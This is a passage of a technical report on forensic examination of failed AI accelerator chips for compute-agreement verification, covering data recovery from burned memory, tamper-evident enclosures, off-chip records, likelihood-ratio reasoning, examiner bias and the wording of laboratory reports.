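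A surge left visible holes in the packages of both the memory chip and the processor. Inside the memory chip, metal melted, part of the silicon evaporated, and molten gold from a bond wire filled the cavity. Skorobogatov and Vertal estimate that the temperature there, only a few hundred micrometres from the memory cells, exceeded 3,000°C.

The recovery relied heavily on practice with undamaged chips:

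1. Skorobogatov and Vertal bought several versions of the memory chip and identified the one that matched.
2. They wrote known data to two blank chips and imaged the charge in their cells with an electron microscope, which showed where the chip stores each bit.
3. They removed the silicon behind the damaged chip's memory cells and imaged the charge in the same way.
4. They converted the image into data and checked it against the chip's error-correction codes, which add six bits to every 32 bits of data. They found no errors.
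5. They transferred the data to a working module of the same type, which ordinary crash-analysis software could read.

The recovered record showed that the driver had braked for about four and a half seconds before the collision, slowing from 54 to 19 kilometres an hour. The result is impressive, but it is a single case in which the burn had missed the memory cells. Matching error codes confirm only that the laboratory read the memory correctly, and some of the stored data could still be false.

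The crash report puts the accident 23,872 ignition cycles before the download, although the paper concludes that the accident destroyed the memory chip. The paper doesn't explain the gap. The van may have kept running long after the accident, or the final count may have come from the replacement module. In a disputed case, a laboratory should keep the raw memory image separate from anything it reads through replacement hardware.

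An accelerator would be much harder. The van's memory chip held 16 kilobytes and was made with a 130-nanometre process. Skorobogatov and Vertal expect chips with smaller features to need more sophisticated preparation and imaging, and larger memories to need automation. An accelerator's memory stacks also lose their contents soon after the power goes off, so any log kept only there is gone before the chip reaches a laboratory.

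The flash memory chips on the accelerator's board, which store firmware and sometimes error records, are probably the best candidates for recovery. If the burn did not damage them, the laboratory may be able to read them normally. If it did, recovery may take much more work than it did for the chip from the van, because a 16-megabyte flash chip holds 1,024 times as much data. Skorobogatov and Vertal argue that encryption would not prevent recovery, but the workarounds they mention seem to need a chip that still runs. If the only copy of the encryption key was in a burned processor, the laboratory might recover all the data but be unable to decrypt it.

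A dead chip may also still contain its private key, so whoever issued the key should cancel it as soon as the owner reports the failure. Owners will want limits on what inspectors may read, since a laboratory that can recover a log could also recover trade secrets.

### Enclosures with a physical fingerprint

Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose sealing one or more accelerators in an enclosure with a security processor. Doing this before a chip fails could provide better evidence of tampering. They consider tamper evidence enough to verify past use. Guarantees about future use would need an enclosure that also disables the accelerator when somebody breaks in.

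One option is to build a physically unclonable function (PUF) into the enclosure. A PUF turns tiny manufacturing differences into a fingerprint that is hard to copy. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes one that uses a mesh of electrodes. A circuit measures the capacitance between the electrodes, meaning how much charge they store at a given voltage, and calculates a secret key from the measurements. Breaking through the mesh changes the capacitance, so the circuit can no longer produce the key needed to unlock the protected data.

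Earlier enclosures continuously monitored the resistance of a mesh, which required a battery and shortened the device's life. A fingerprint stays in the material even with the power off, so it would help with a chip that fails in March and reaches inspectors in June. If the enclosure still produces the right key in June, that is good evidence that nobody broke through it in the meantime.

Measuring a fingerprint can take seconds, which Petrie and Aarne warn may be too slow to stop some attacks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that once the circuit has produced the key, it could switch to continuous monitoring and delete the key if it detects a breach.

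Heat and other changes in the environment also alter the fingerprint. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) notes that designers can correct for many predictable effects, but random measurement noise always remains, so they have to tolerate small differences. If the tolerance is too tight, an untampered enclosure will fail the check, and if it is too loose, a small hole may go undetected.

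A failed accelerator is hard to assess because the heat that made it fail may also have warped the enclosure or destroyed the measuring circuit. If so, the laboratory should examine the mesh directly. Cut and rejoined electrodes would be much stronger evidence of tampering than a missing key.

### Sensors and self-destruction

Radio sensing can detect tampering in a larger space, such as a whole server. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) placed antennas inside a metal case and measured how its contents reflected and scattered the signal. In an empty box, the system detected needles 0.1 millimetres thick once they were 16 millimetres inside. In a running server, where fans and temperature changes disturb the signal, it reliably detected 1-millimetre needles at a depth of 40 millimetres over 10 days.

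Ten days is a short test for equipment that may run for years. The system also needs a battery. Staat and colleagues say that even a temporary loss of power must count as a loss of integrity, because someone could have altered the monitor while it was off. Under that rule, an honest owner would come under suspicion if the battery ran out.

Sensors inside the chip can guard against probing. *iPROBE V2* (Gao, Wang and colleagues) proposes running shield wires above and below the sensitive circuits and comparing the signal on each with a protected copy. If someone cuts through a shield wire, the signals no longer match, and the chip can reset or erase its secrets. In a computer model of an encryption circuit, the shields reduced the area exposed to probing by nearly 80%. The design assumes that only a complete cut will trigger the alarm, because sensors detect partial cuts unreliably.

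These sensors don't work without power, but a cut shield wire stays cut, so the laboratory can check for cuts later. The shields would not reveal optical probing, because it doesn't cut wires.

A chip that detects tampering may also destroy the evidence of it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which breaking into the enclosure erases the private key and can permanently disable the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses, so an inspector might see only a dead chip. Petrie and Aarne also consider burning out critical parts with stored electrical charge or a reactive coating, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* mentions releasing acid or shattering the silicon. The results could look much like the burns, corrosion and cracks on chips that failed from wear or accident.

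Designers could avoid this confusion by making the response recognisable, for example with a fixed pattern of blown fuses across the die that a power surge would be very unlikely to produce. The manufacturer should also give the laboratory a reference chip on which it has deliberately triggered the response. The pattern would show that the response had been triggered, but not what triggered it.

### Records outside the chip

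Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send frequent "all OK" signals, so that inspectors can investigate any chip that stops sending them. If the chip signs each message and someone other than the owner stores it, the record remains even if the chip is destroyed. With hourly messages, the last one would date the failure, or the start of any interference that stopped the messages, to within about an hour. A thief with the chip's key could forge later messages but couldn't change those already stored elsewhere.

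Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a log for the whole data centre. Equipment on the centre's outside connections would calculate hashes, short codes that change if the data changes, for all traffic in and out. Inspectors would keep the hashes while the owner kept the data. They could later pick hashes at random and have the matching data sent to a secure facility for checking. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

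This log doesn't depend on any accelerator surviving, but it can't show which accelerator did the work or whether anyone opened one. The design still needs testing on real hardware.

Knowing how often chips normally fail could help inspectors spot false reports of failure. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s was interrupted 419 times in 54 days. From this, Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 hours of accelerator time, or about 96 a day in a cluster of 200,000. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the same cluster would replace only about 2.5 accelerators a day. Most interruptions presumably end with a restart rather than a dead chip, so inspectors need to specify whether they are counting interruptions or dead chips.

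Over 30 days, 96 interruptions a day add up to 2,880, and chance alone would typically shift that total by about 54. Five false interruptions a day would add 150. That would look suspicious if inspectors knew the normal rate precisely, but they would have to estimate it from similar clusters.

Cameras and door records can show who had access to the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes tamper-evident cameras that outside parties could check. Scher and Thiergart list video and seals among the tamper-evident measures that could be ready in one to five years, but note that these only help detect violators and must be backed by enforcement. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that uses guards, access controls and wiring inspections to avoid in-depth inspection of the silicon. That would avoid many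 of the problems with laboratory analysis, but only as long as the hardware stays securely guarded.

| Record | What remains if the accelerator fails | What a bad or missing reading shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint enclosure | The fingerprint, though reading it needs a working circuit | The enclosure changed or the circuit broke |
| Battery-powered mesh or radio monitor | Monitoring until the battery runs out, and any stored alarm | A breach, a flat battery or an innocent change in the case |
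| On-chip shield | The wires, unless the damage reached them | A wire or sensor failed, through tampering, wear or burning |
| Signed "all OK" messages | Every message already stored elsewhere | The chip stopped, lost its connection or somebody interfered |
| Traffic log | All the hashes, plus the data if the owner kept it | The owner's data is missing or does not match the traffic |
| Camera footage | Everything recorded before and after the failure | The camera failed or somebody stopped it |

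### Defeating the records, and innocent failures

Supporters of these measures can reply that leaving no marks on the die is no longer enough to escape detection. To probe a sealed accelerator optically, an attacker would have to open the enclosure, restore its fingerprint, explain the missing messages and stay off camera. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends protections that check and trigger each other, so that an attacker can't study and defeat them one at a time.

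The reply is persuasive for attacks that require opening the enclosure, but less so for measurements taken from outside it. Petrie and Aarne also think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, although the cost per device is hard to estimate.

The records can also fail when nobody has tampered with anything. If an enclosure gives a false alarm once in 1,000 years of use, a data centre with 100,000 of them would have about 100 false alarms a year. Technicians also have to open enclosures for maintenance, and an owner could use a repair as cover for tampering. If an enclosure holds 72 accelerators and each has a 0.45% chance of failing in a year, there is a 28% chance that at least one will fail that year. Petrie and Aarne suggest strict rules for maintenance, or sealing in spare accelerators so that nobody has to open the enclosure after a few failures.

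A single accident can set off several alarms, so they are not necessarily independent evidence. A coolant leak, for example, could break the accelerator, distort the enclosure and stop the messages within minutes. The order of events may be more informative. If the temperature rose before the accelerator stopped and the enclosure failed, an accident is a good explanation. It is a less convincing one if the enclosure failed first, in a cool machine that had been working normally.

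## How confident a finding of tampering can be

A verdict of "tampered" or "not tampered" leaves out most of what an inspector needs to know. An examiner may be almost certain that somebody opened a package but have no idea who did it or whether they had permission. The examiner should therefore assess four claims separately, because each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What the laboratory can contribute | What has to come from elsewhere |
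|---|---|---|
| Somebody opened the package | Often a firm answer, if the lid seam and filler survive | Service history that might explain the opening |
| Somebody altered the circuit | A firm answer, if the altered area survives and the laboratory searches it | Design files that show which connections belong there |
| The act was deliberate and unauthorised | Good evidence that it was deliberate | The manufacturer's records of its own edits, repairs and analyses |
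| A particular party did it | Little beyond the type of tool and the order of the marks | Custody records, power logs and camera footage |

Opening and alteration don't always go together. Somebody can open a package and read a key without changing a wire, or edit a bare die without removing a lid. A laboratory that rules out one should still look for signs of the other.

A confirmed edit is good evidence of a deliberate act, but an examiner cannot tell from microscopy whether the act was authorised. That depends on what the manufacturer, the owner and any agreement allowed.

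Laboratory work reveals least about who was responsible. Traces of gallium point to a common type of ion-beam tool, which manufacturers, universities and commercial laboratories in many countries own. The order in which the marks were made can help a little more, since the chip's owner probably didn't make a scratch that lies under undisturbed factory filler.

The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, similarly distinguishes between where a material came from, what somebody did, and whether they committed an offence. For an accelerator, the questions might be whether a speck of platinum came from an ion beam, whether somebody used the beam to join two wires, and whether the owner broke an agreement. Under the guidance, experts should leave questions of criminal liability to the court. Under an agreement on AI chips, the inspectorate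 or the governments involved would make that decision.

When the evidence on a hard question is thin, answering an easier one instead can mislead. ENFSI, a network of European forensic laboratories, gives an example in its *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015). Somebody is accused of kicking in a double-glazed window. The examiner expects to find many fragments from both panes on the suspect's clothes, but finds only two, both matching the same pane. Reporting only the match would be misleading, because the lack of other fragments also bears on the accusation.

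Somebody who edited a chip through the back would probably have left a thinned area and a hole, as well as gallium from the ion beam. An examiner who finds only a trace of gallium should take into account that the thinned area and the hole are missing.

### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable a finding is if somebody tampered with the chip than if nobody did:

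likelihood ratio = probability of the finding if somebody tampered / probability of the finding if nobody did

A ratio above 1 supports tampering and a ratio below 1 supports innocence. Inspectors then combine the ratio with how likely tampering seemed beforehand. The calculation uses odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

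The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose somebody has tampered with 1 in 1,000 returned chips. A replaced lid appears on 90% of the tampered chips and 5% of the rest, so its likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18.

Among 100,000 returned chips, 100 have been tampered with, and 90 of those have a replaced lid. But 4,995 of the other 99,900 also have a replaced lid. The chance that a chip with a replaced lid has been tampered with is therefore 90 in 5,085, or about 1.8%.

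Foreign metal bridging a security circuit is much stronger evidence. If its likelihood ratio is 10,000, that finding alone raises the odds of tampering from 1:999 to about 10:1, a probability of about 91%.

A clean search lowers the probability of an edit, but not by much. If the search catches 70% of edits, an edited chip has a 30% chance of a clean result. An unedited chip almost always gives one, provided false alarms are rare, so a clean result multiplies the odds of an edit by about 0.3. With no other evidence, this lowers the probability from 0.1% to 0.03%. If the chip also has a replaced lid, the probability falls from 1.8% to about 0.5%, which is still five times the initial 0.1%.

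That calculation treats every case of tampering as an edit. If half the cases involve reading a key without altering the circuit, a search for edits will miss them all. The ratio for tampering of any kind is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so the clean result is even weaker evidence against tampering.

The starting probability matters as much as the finding. The table shows the probability of tampering after a single finding, for three starting points.

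| Likelihood ratio | Starting at 1 in 1,000 | Starting at 1 in 100 | Starting at 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| 18 | 1.8% | 15% | 67% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 50% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

The starting probability of tampering might be 1 in 1,000 for a chip from a random sample and 1 in 10 for one with a broken seal and an unexplained off period. The examiner is poorly placed to choose this figure because it depends on evidence from outside the laboratory, such as intelligence reports and the owner's record. The laboratory should therefore report the likelihood ratio and leave the starting probability to the inspectors.

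Readers often take "this finding is 18 times more probable if somebody tampered" to mean that tampering is 18 times more probable than innocence. The Forensic Science Regulator calls this error the transposed conditional, or the prosecutor's fallacy. In the example, innocence is still about 55 times more probable than tampering after the examiner finds the replaced lid.

### Tampering compared with what?

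A likelihood ratio compares two explanations, so changing either one can change the ratio. ENFSI warns that choosing "he has nothing to do with it" as the alternative might make the evidence look as strong as possible.

Factory variation might make the lid look replaced on 0.1% of chips that nobody has ever opened. If that is the alternative to tampering, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.001 = 900. Another alternative is that the manufacturer opened the chip to investigate a fault and glued the lid back on. If 90% of chips with that history have a visibly replaced lid, the ratio is 1, and the lid does not help distinguish tampering from the manufacturer's work. The 5% in the worked case is an average over all innocent histories, so a service record can change the ratio without new laboratory work.

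Both explanations can also be wrong. For example, a counterfeiter might have replaced the lid to sell an old chip as new. The laboratory should compare tampering with each plausible alternative separately and state which ones it considered.

An owner may refuse to explain the damage. When the accused gives no account, the Forensic Science Regulator generally lets an examiner supply an alternative explanation, provided the examiner says in the report that it didn't come from the accused and offers to revisit the evaluation if the accused later gives one. An examiner who can't think of a reasonable alternative should describe the findings without saying how strongly they support tampering.

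### Findings that share a cause

An examiner can multiply the likelihood ratios of two findings only if, under each explanation, one finding doesn't make the other more likely. Marks left by the same repair don't meet this condition, because finding one makes the others more likely.

Suppose the chip in the worked case also has resoldered joints and flux residue. Each of these signs, like the replaced lid, appears on 90% of tampered chips and 5% of untampered ones, a ratio of 18. Multiplying the three ratios gives 18 × 18 × 18 = 5,832, which would raise the probability of tampering from 0.1% to about 85%.

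But suppose the same 5% of innocent chips have all three marks because a workshop repaired them, and the same 90% of tampered chips have all three. The ratio for the three marks together is then 0.90 / 0.05, which is still 18, and the probability is still 1.8%. The second and third marks add nothing because every chip with the first also has the other two. Real marks will usually overlap only partly, so the correct ratio will be somewhere in between. The examiner can estimate it by checking how often chips with a replaced lid also have resoldered joints.

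Evidence from different kinds of sources is more likely to be independent. A repair could explain the lid, the solder and the flux, but not a second device that proves its identity with the same private key.

Double-counting can also happen outside the laboratory. If inspectors tell the examiner that an intelligence agency suspects the owner, this may influence how the examiner interprets an ambiguous mark. If it does, and the inspectors then combine the laboratory's finding with the same intelligence, they count the suspicion twice.

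### Where real ratios could come from

There seems to be no published error rate for detecting tampering in failed AI accelerators. Puschner and colleagues tested a search for planted changes, but they used undamaged chips and changes that imitated those made at a factory. Any ratio a laboratory gives for a failed accelerator today therefore rests mainly on judgement. Other ways of verifying AI agreements have a similar gap. For example, Ansari notes that no published study quantifies how often power monitoring would misidentify other work as AI training.

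#### Evidence from counterfeit detection

The closest established field is detecting counterfeit parts. The *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016), from the engineering standards body SAE, sets out how laboratories should test parts of uncertain origin. Its tests may detect malicious tampering, but the standard was not designed to do so. It also states that no amount of testing can confirm that a part is authentic without an unbroken chain of custody. A companion document, *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method*, gives a way to calculate how well a set of tests covers known counterfeit defects, but it excludes tampered devices.

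Das (2026), in *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year*, reported that a full update of the standard was still in progress in April, with tampering among the planned additions. One new method looks for unwanted behaviour in a map of the circuit recovered from the chip itself.

Even the new edition may not cover every kind of tampering that matters for AI chips. *SAE AS6171* (Azarian, 2022) defines a tampered part as one deliberately altered to perform a hidden function or depart from its expected performance. That definition would exclude a chip whose key somebody had read without changing anything.

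Laboratories have made frequent errors when testing for counterfeit components. Foster (2022), of the US Defense Logistics Agency, describes several round-robin trials, in which different laboratories test the same components and compare their results. Rates of false alarms or misses typically exceeded 10% and reached as high as 64%. The laboratories varied widely in how well they detected counterfeits, and their accuracy was linked to staff turnover. Results improved from year to year after the organisers gave each laboratory detailed feedback.

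If a laboratory wrongly flagged 10% of untampered chips and missed 10% of tampered ones, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. For a chip with a 1 in 1,000 prior probability of tampering, a positive result would still leave the probability below 1%. These error rates may not apply to accelerators, since a platinum bridge is less ambiguous than a suspicious label but also much harder to find.

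Richman, Azarian and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *Analysis of Standards-Based Counterfeit Microelectronics Detection Methods*. They had a laboratory test genuine, falsely marked and cloned parts, and concluded that the standard's methods detect counterfeits effectively. But two of the cloned part numbers had only a few defects, all of which a counterfeiter could correct. A high success rate against today's counterfeits may therefore be a poor guide to how well the methods would work against a more careful counterfeiter, and the same is probably true for detecting tampering.

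They describe their results as the first quantitative data on counterfeit testing to include the performance of individual methods. The counterfeit-testing industry, though much larger than the field of tampering examination, has therefore only recently begun to publish the kind of figures that tampering examinations would need.

#### Lessons from criminal forensics

Criminal courts relied on some forensic methods for decades before anyone measured how often those methods were wrong. In 2009, the US National Research Council published a critical review of forensic science at Congress's request. ASIS International's *Flawed Forensics* (2017) reports that the council found many problems, including a lack of strong protocols and standards for analysing and reporting evidence.

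In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) argued that the only way to establish the reliability of a method that depends heavily on human judgement is to test how often examiners get the right answer. PCAST calls this a black-box test. The slides that summarise its review list two methods whose reliability had been established by clear tests, three with no tests at all, one with only a single properly designed test, and one that tests supported only within a certain range.

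Some parts of a tampering examination depend more on judgement than others. An instrument can measure how much platinum a deposit contains, and another laboratory can repeat the measurement. Deciding whether a glue seam looks reopened, or whether a melted gap began as a cut, is much closer to the judgements that worried PCAST.

#### How large a ratio can be

Examining untouched chips can't by itself justify a ratio as large as 10,000. Suppose a laboratory takes apart 100 untouched chips and finds no foreign metal bridges. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, so this result supports a ratio of no more than about 33. To support a ratio of 10,000, the laboratory would have to take apart about 30,000 untouched chips and find no bridges.

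The argument for a very large ratio therefore has to come from physics, which gives good reason to think that innocent causes produce bridges of platinum and gallium extremely rarely.

This argument doesn't cover laboratory mistakes, such as mixing up two samples or contaminating an instrument. If the laboratory wrongly reports a bridge on 1 in 1,000 innocent chips, the ratio can't exceed 1,000, however rare real bridges are, and the probability in the worked case can't exceed about 50%. ENFSI makes a similar point about DNA, where the usual figure for a chance match leaves out laboratory error. The Forensic Science Regulator thinks a ratio above 1,000 is unlikely for a single observation without a relevant, high-quality set of data.

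To show with 95% confidence that it wrongly reports tampering in fewer than 1% of untampered chips, a laboratory would have to examine 299 such chips without a false alarm. NASA's Goddard laboratory performs 20 to 30 failure analyses a year, so at that rate the work would take at least 10 years. Several laboratories could share it, using accelerators that failed in well-guarded data centres. These chips would be cheap because they no longer work, and they would have the burns and cracks that make real cases difficult.

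Fewer chips are enough for a rough estimate of how often a laboratory misses tampering. If it finds 14 of 20 planted edits, its measured detection rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The likelihood ratio for a clean search could then range from about 0.54 to 0.12. A report that gives the ratio as 0.3 should also give this range.

### Examiners and case information

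Knowing the background of a case can change how examiners judge the evidence. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) showed five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints each, and told them it was a pair the FBI had notoriously matched by mistake. Each pair actually came from the examiner's own past work, and the examiner had judged it to be a match. Three now decided that the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide, and one repeated the original judgement. Five people is a very small sample, but each examiner judged the same prints both times.

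The same effect can easily occur in tampering examinations. An examiner who has heard that the owner cheated before may see two layers of glue where a colleague sees a single uneven one. One who has read about a coolant leak may be too quick to blame it for corrosion.

The Forensic Science Regulator recommends giving experts the information their task requires and withholding the rest. Someone examining an accelerator needs to know its model, production lot and any hazards, such as a charged capacitor, but not who owned it, which government made the accusation or what the other evidence suggests.

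The examiner needs the service history to interpret the marks but may be swayed by it while looking for them. One solution is for the examiner to describe every mark and sign the description before reading the service history, then record any change of opinion. Reviewers can then see which conclusions came from the chip and which came from the service history.

ENFSI adds a step before the examination starts, in which the examiner writes down what the work might find and estimates how probable each result would be under each explanation. This makes it harder to decide afterwards that an unexpected mark is what tampering should look like. It can also save a chip from being destroyed needlessly, because a test isn't worth doing if its likely results are equally probable under both explanations. If the results are already known, ENFSI suggests asking a colleague who hasn't seen them to make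 the estimates.

### Checking the laboratory's work

A coordinator outside the examining team can hide which chip is under suspicion by labeling the returned chip and several reference chips with code numbers instead of names. The reference chips should include failed ones, because the examiners will recognize the returned chip if it is the only burned one in the batch.

The coordinator should also plant test chips among the real cases. Some should have known edits and others innocent repairs, so that the tests measure both misses and false alarms. The edits should vary in difficulty, because a laboratory that finds only clumsy ones could otherwise score misleadingly well. The Forensic Science Regulator prefers tests in which experts don't know they are being tested, but accepts that these are difficult to run. A planted chip, for example, would need a believable history as well as believable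 damage.

A second laboratory should reach its opinion before it learns what the first one concluded. If each laboratory wrongly flags 1% of the chips nobody tampered with, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will wrongly flag only 1 in 10,000 of those chips. But if they analyse the same slice, and the first laboratory contaminated it while cutting, both may report the same false result. The second laboratory should therefore prepare its own sample from untouched material wherever it can.

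A second laboratory can repeat the analysis only if the first leaves some of the evidence intact. Sports drug testers divide each urine sample between two bottles and keep one sealed in case the athlete disputes the result. A chip is harder to divide because an edit may exist in only one place. Even so, the examiner could take a thin slice from one end of a deposit 200 nanometres long, for example, and leave the rest in place. Both sides should put their seals on the part that is kept. If the evidence is too small to divide, both sides' experts should watch the analysis and receive the raw data immediately.

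### Who runs the laboratory

Experts can unintentionally favour the side that hires them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offender files for risk. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. The effect may be weaker in chip examination, which involves more measurement than scoring a file, but it is unlikely to disappear.

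The chip's manufacturer has the most expertise, as well as the design files, reference chips and records of its own edits. It also has conflicting interests. It may be reluctant to admit that somebody defeated its security features, or to accuse a large customer. But if a manufacturing defect caused the failure, a finding of tampering would spare the manufacturer the blame.

The owner's laboratory has a reason to attribute the failure to wear, and the accuser's laboratory has a reason to confirm the accusation. If the accuser's laboratory ever holds the chip alone, the owner can also claim that it planted the evidence. A photograph of the suspicious area taken before either side had sole custody would help settle such a dispute, but the area may be deep inside the die, where nobody could have photographed it.

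An independent laboratory should therefore lead the examination, for a fee that doesn't depend on the result. Each side could nominate a second laboratory to receive part of the retained evidence. The manufacturer would answer technical questions without learning which owner or government was involved. Its answers also need checking, because a statement that it has no record of editing a chip is only as reliable as its records. A manufacturer could address this by giving an outside body the serial number of every chip it edits at the time of the edit, before anyone knows which chips will be disputed.

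### Wording the report

Verbal descriptions of evidence can mislead even careful readers, because different scales attach different numbers to the same words. The table compares part of ENFSI's example scale with the Forensic Science Regulator's scale.

| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI: the findings are... | Forensic Science Regulator: the observations are... |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | more probable | more probable |
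| 100 to 1,000 | appreciably more probable | much more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | much more probable | very much more probable |

"Much more probable" means hundreds of times more probable on one scale and thousands of times on the other. A report for a dispute between governments should include the whole scale it uses.

The two bodies also disagree about what an examiner should do with only experience as a basis. ENFSI wants the examiner to assign numerical probabilities and report the ratio's order of magnitude. The Forensic Science Regulator wants a verbal opinion that is not converted into a number, with a clear statement that it rests on experience alone. ENFSI's approach lets inspectors combine the finding with other evidence more easily, but readers may take the number as more precise than the examiner's experience justifies. Until there are blind trials on accelerators, the verbal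 opinion seems safer for positive findings.

The Forensic Science Regulator warns against using the phrase "consistent with" when only one side has given an account, because the findings may be equally consistent with another explanation. Examiners who find no edits should write "we found no edits" instead of "there are no edits", since they directly know only the first.

Inconclusive results should be acceptable. *Counterfeit Electronic Components Identification* (Goetz and Varma, 2017) describes a case at the defence contractor Northrop Grumman in which a faulty memory chip caused two circuit boards to fail. The investigators compared 15 other suspect parts with a genuine one. According to I-Connect007, which published the case, they found anomalies but could not firmly reject the parts as counterfeit, because coating the contacts with solder before assembly could have caused the same defects.

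The wording below applies these principles to three imaginary chips. All the findings and figures are invented.

A positive report:

> We found a strip of platinum, gallium and carbon joining two wires in the circuit that checks firmware signatures. The strip conducts electricity and passes through layers that the factory had already finished. The manufacturer has no record of editing this chip, and the connection matches no version of the design. In our opinion, these findings are much more probable if somebody edited the chip without authorisation than if the manufacturer edited it and lost the record. The attached scale shows where this wording falls. Our opinion rests on experience and physical reasoning, and other experts may disagree. We have not estimated how likely tampering is, which also depends on evidence we have not seen. We cannot tell from these findings who made the edit or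 whether it caused the failure.

A negative report:

> We found no sign that anybody had opened the package or edited the security circuits. A burn had destroyed 20% of those circuits, and we examined the rest. In blind trials, our method found 14 of 20 planted edits. Allowing for the burned area, a clean result is about twice as likely if nobody edited these circuits as if somebody did, so it is weak evidence that there was no edit. We did not search the rest of the die for edits, and our examination could not detect methods that leave no marks, such as measuring the chip's power use.

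An inconclusive report:

> We found a gap in a wire that helps to lock the chip's test connections. Melting has destroyed the edges of the gap and the layers on both sides of it. Either an electrical fault or a deliberate cut followed by a burn could have caused this damage. We have no sound basis for estimating how probable the damage is under either explanation, so we give no opinion on whether anybody tampered with the chip. We describe the burn as electrically induced physical damage of unknown origin. This result supports neither the owner nor the accuser. We could reassess it if we received voltage records from the building's power supply or another failed chip from the same server. We have kept the surrounding material under seal for a second laboratory.
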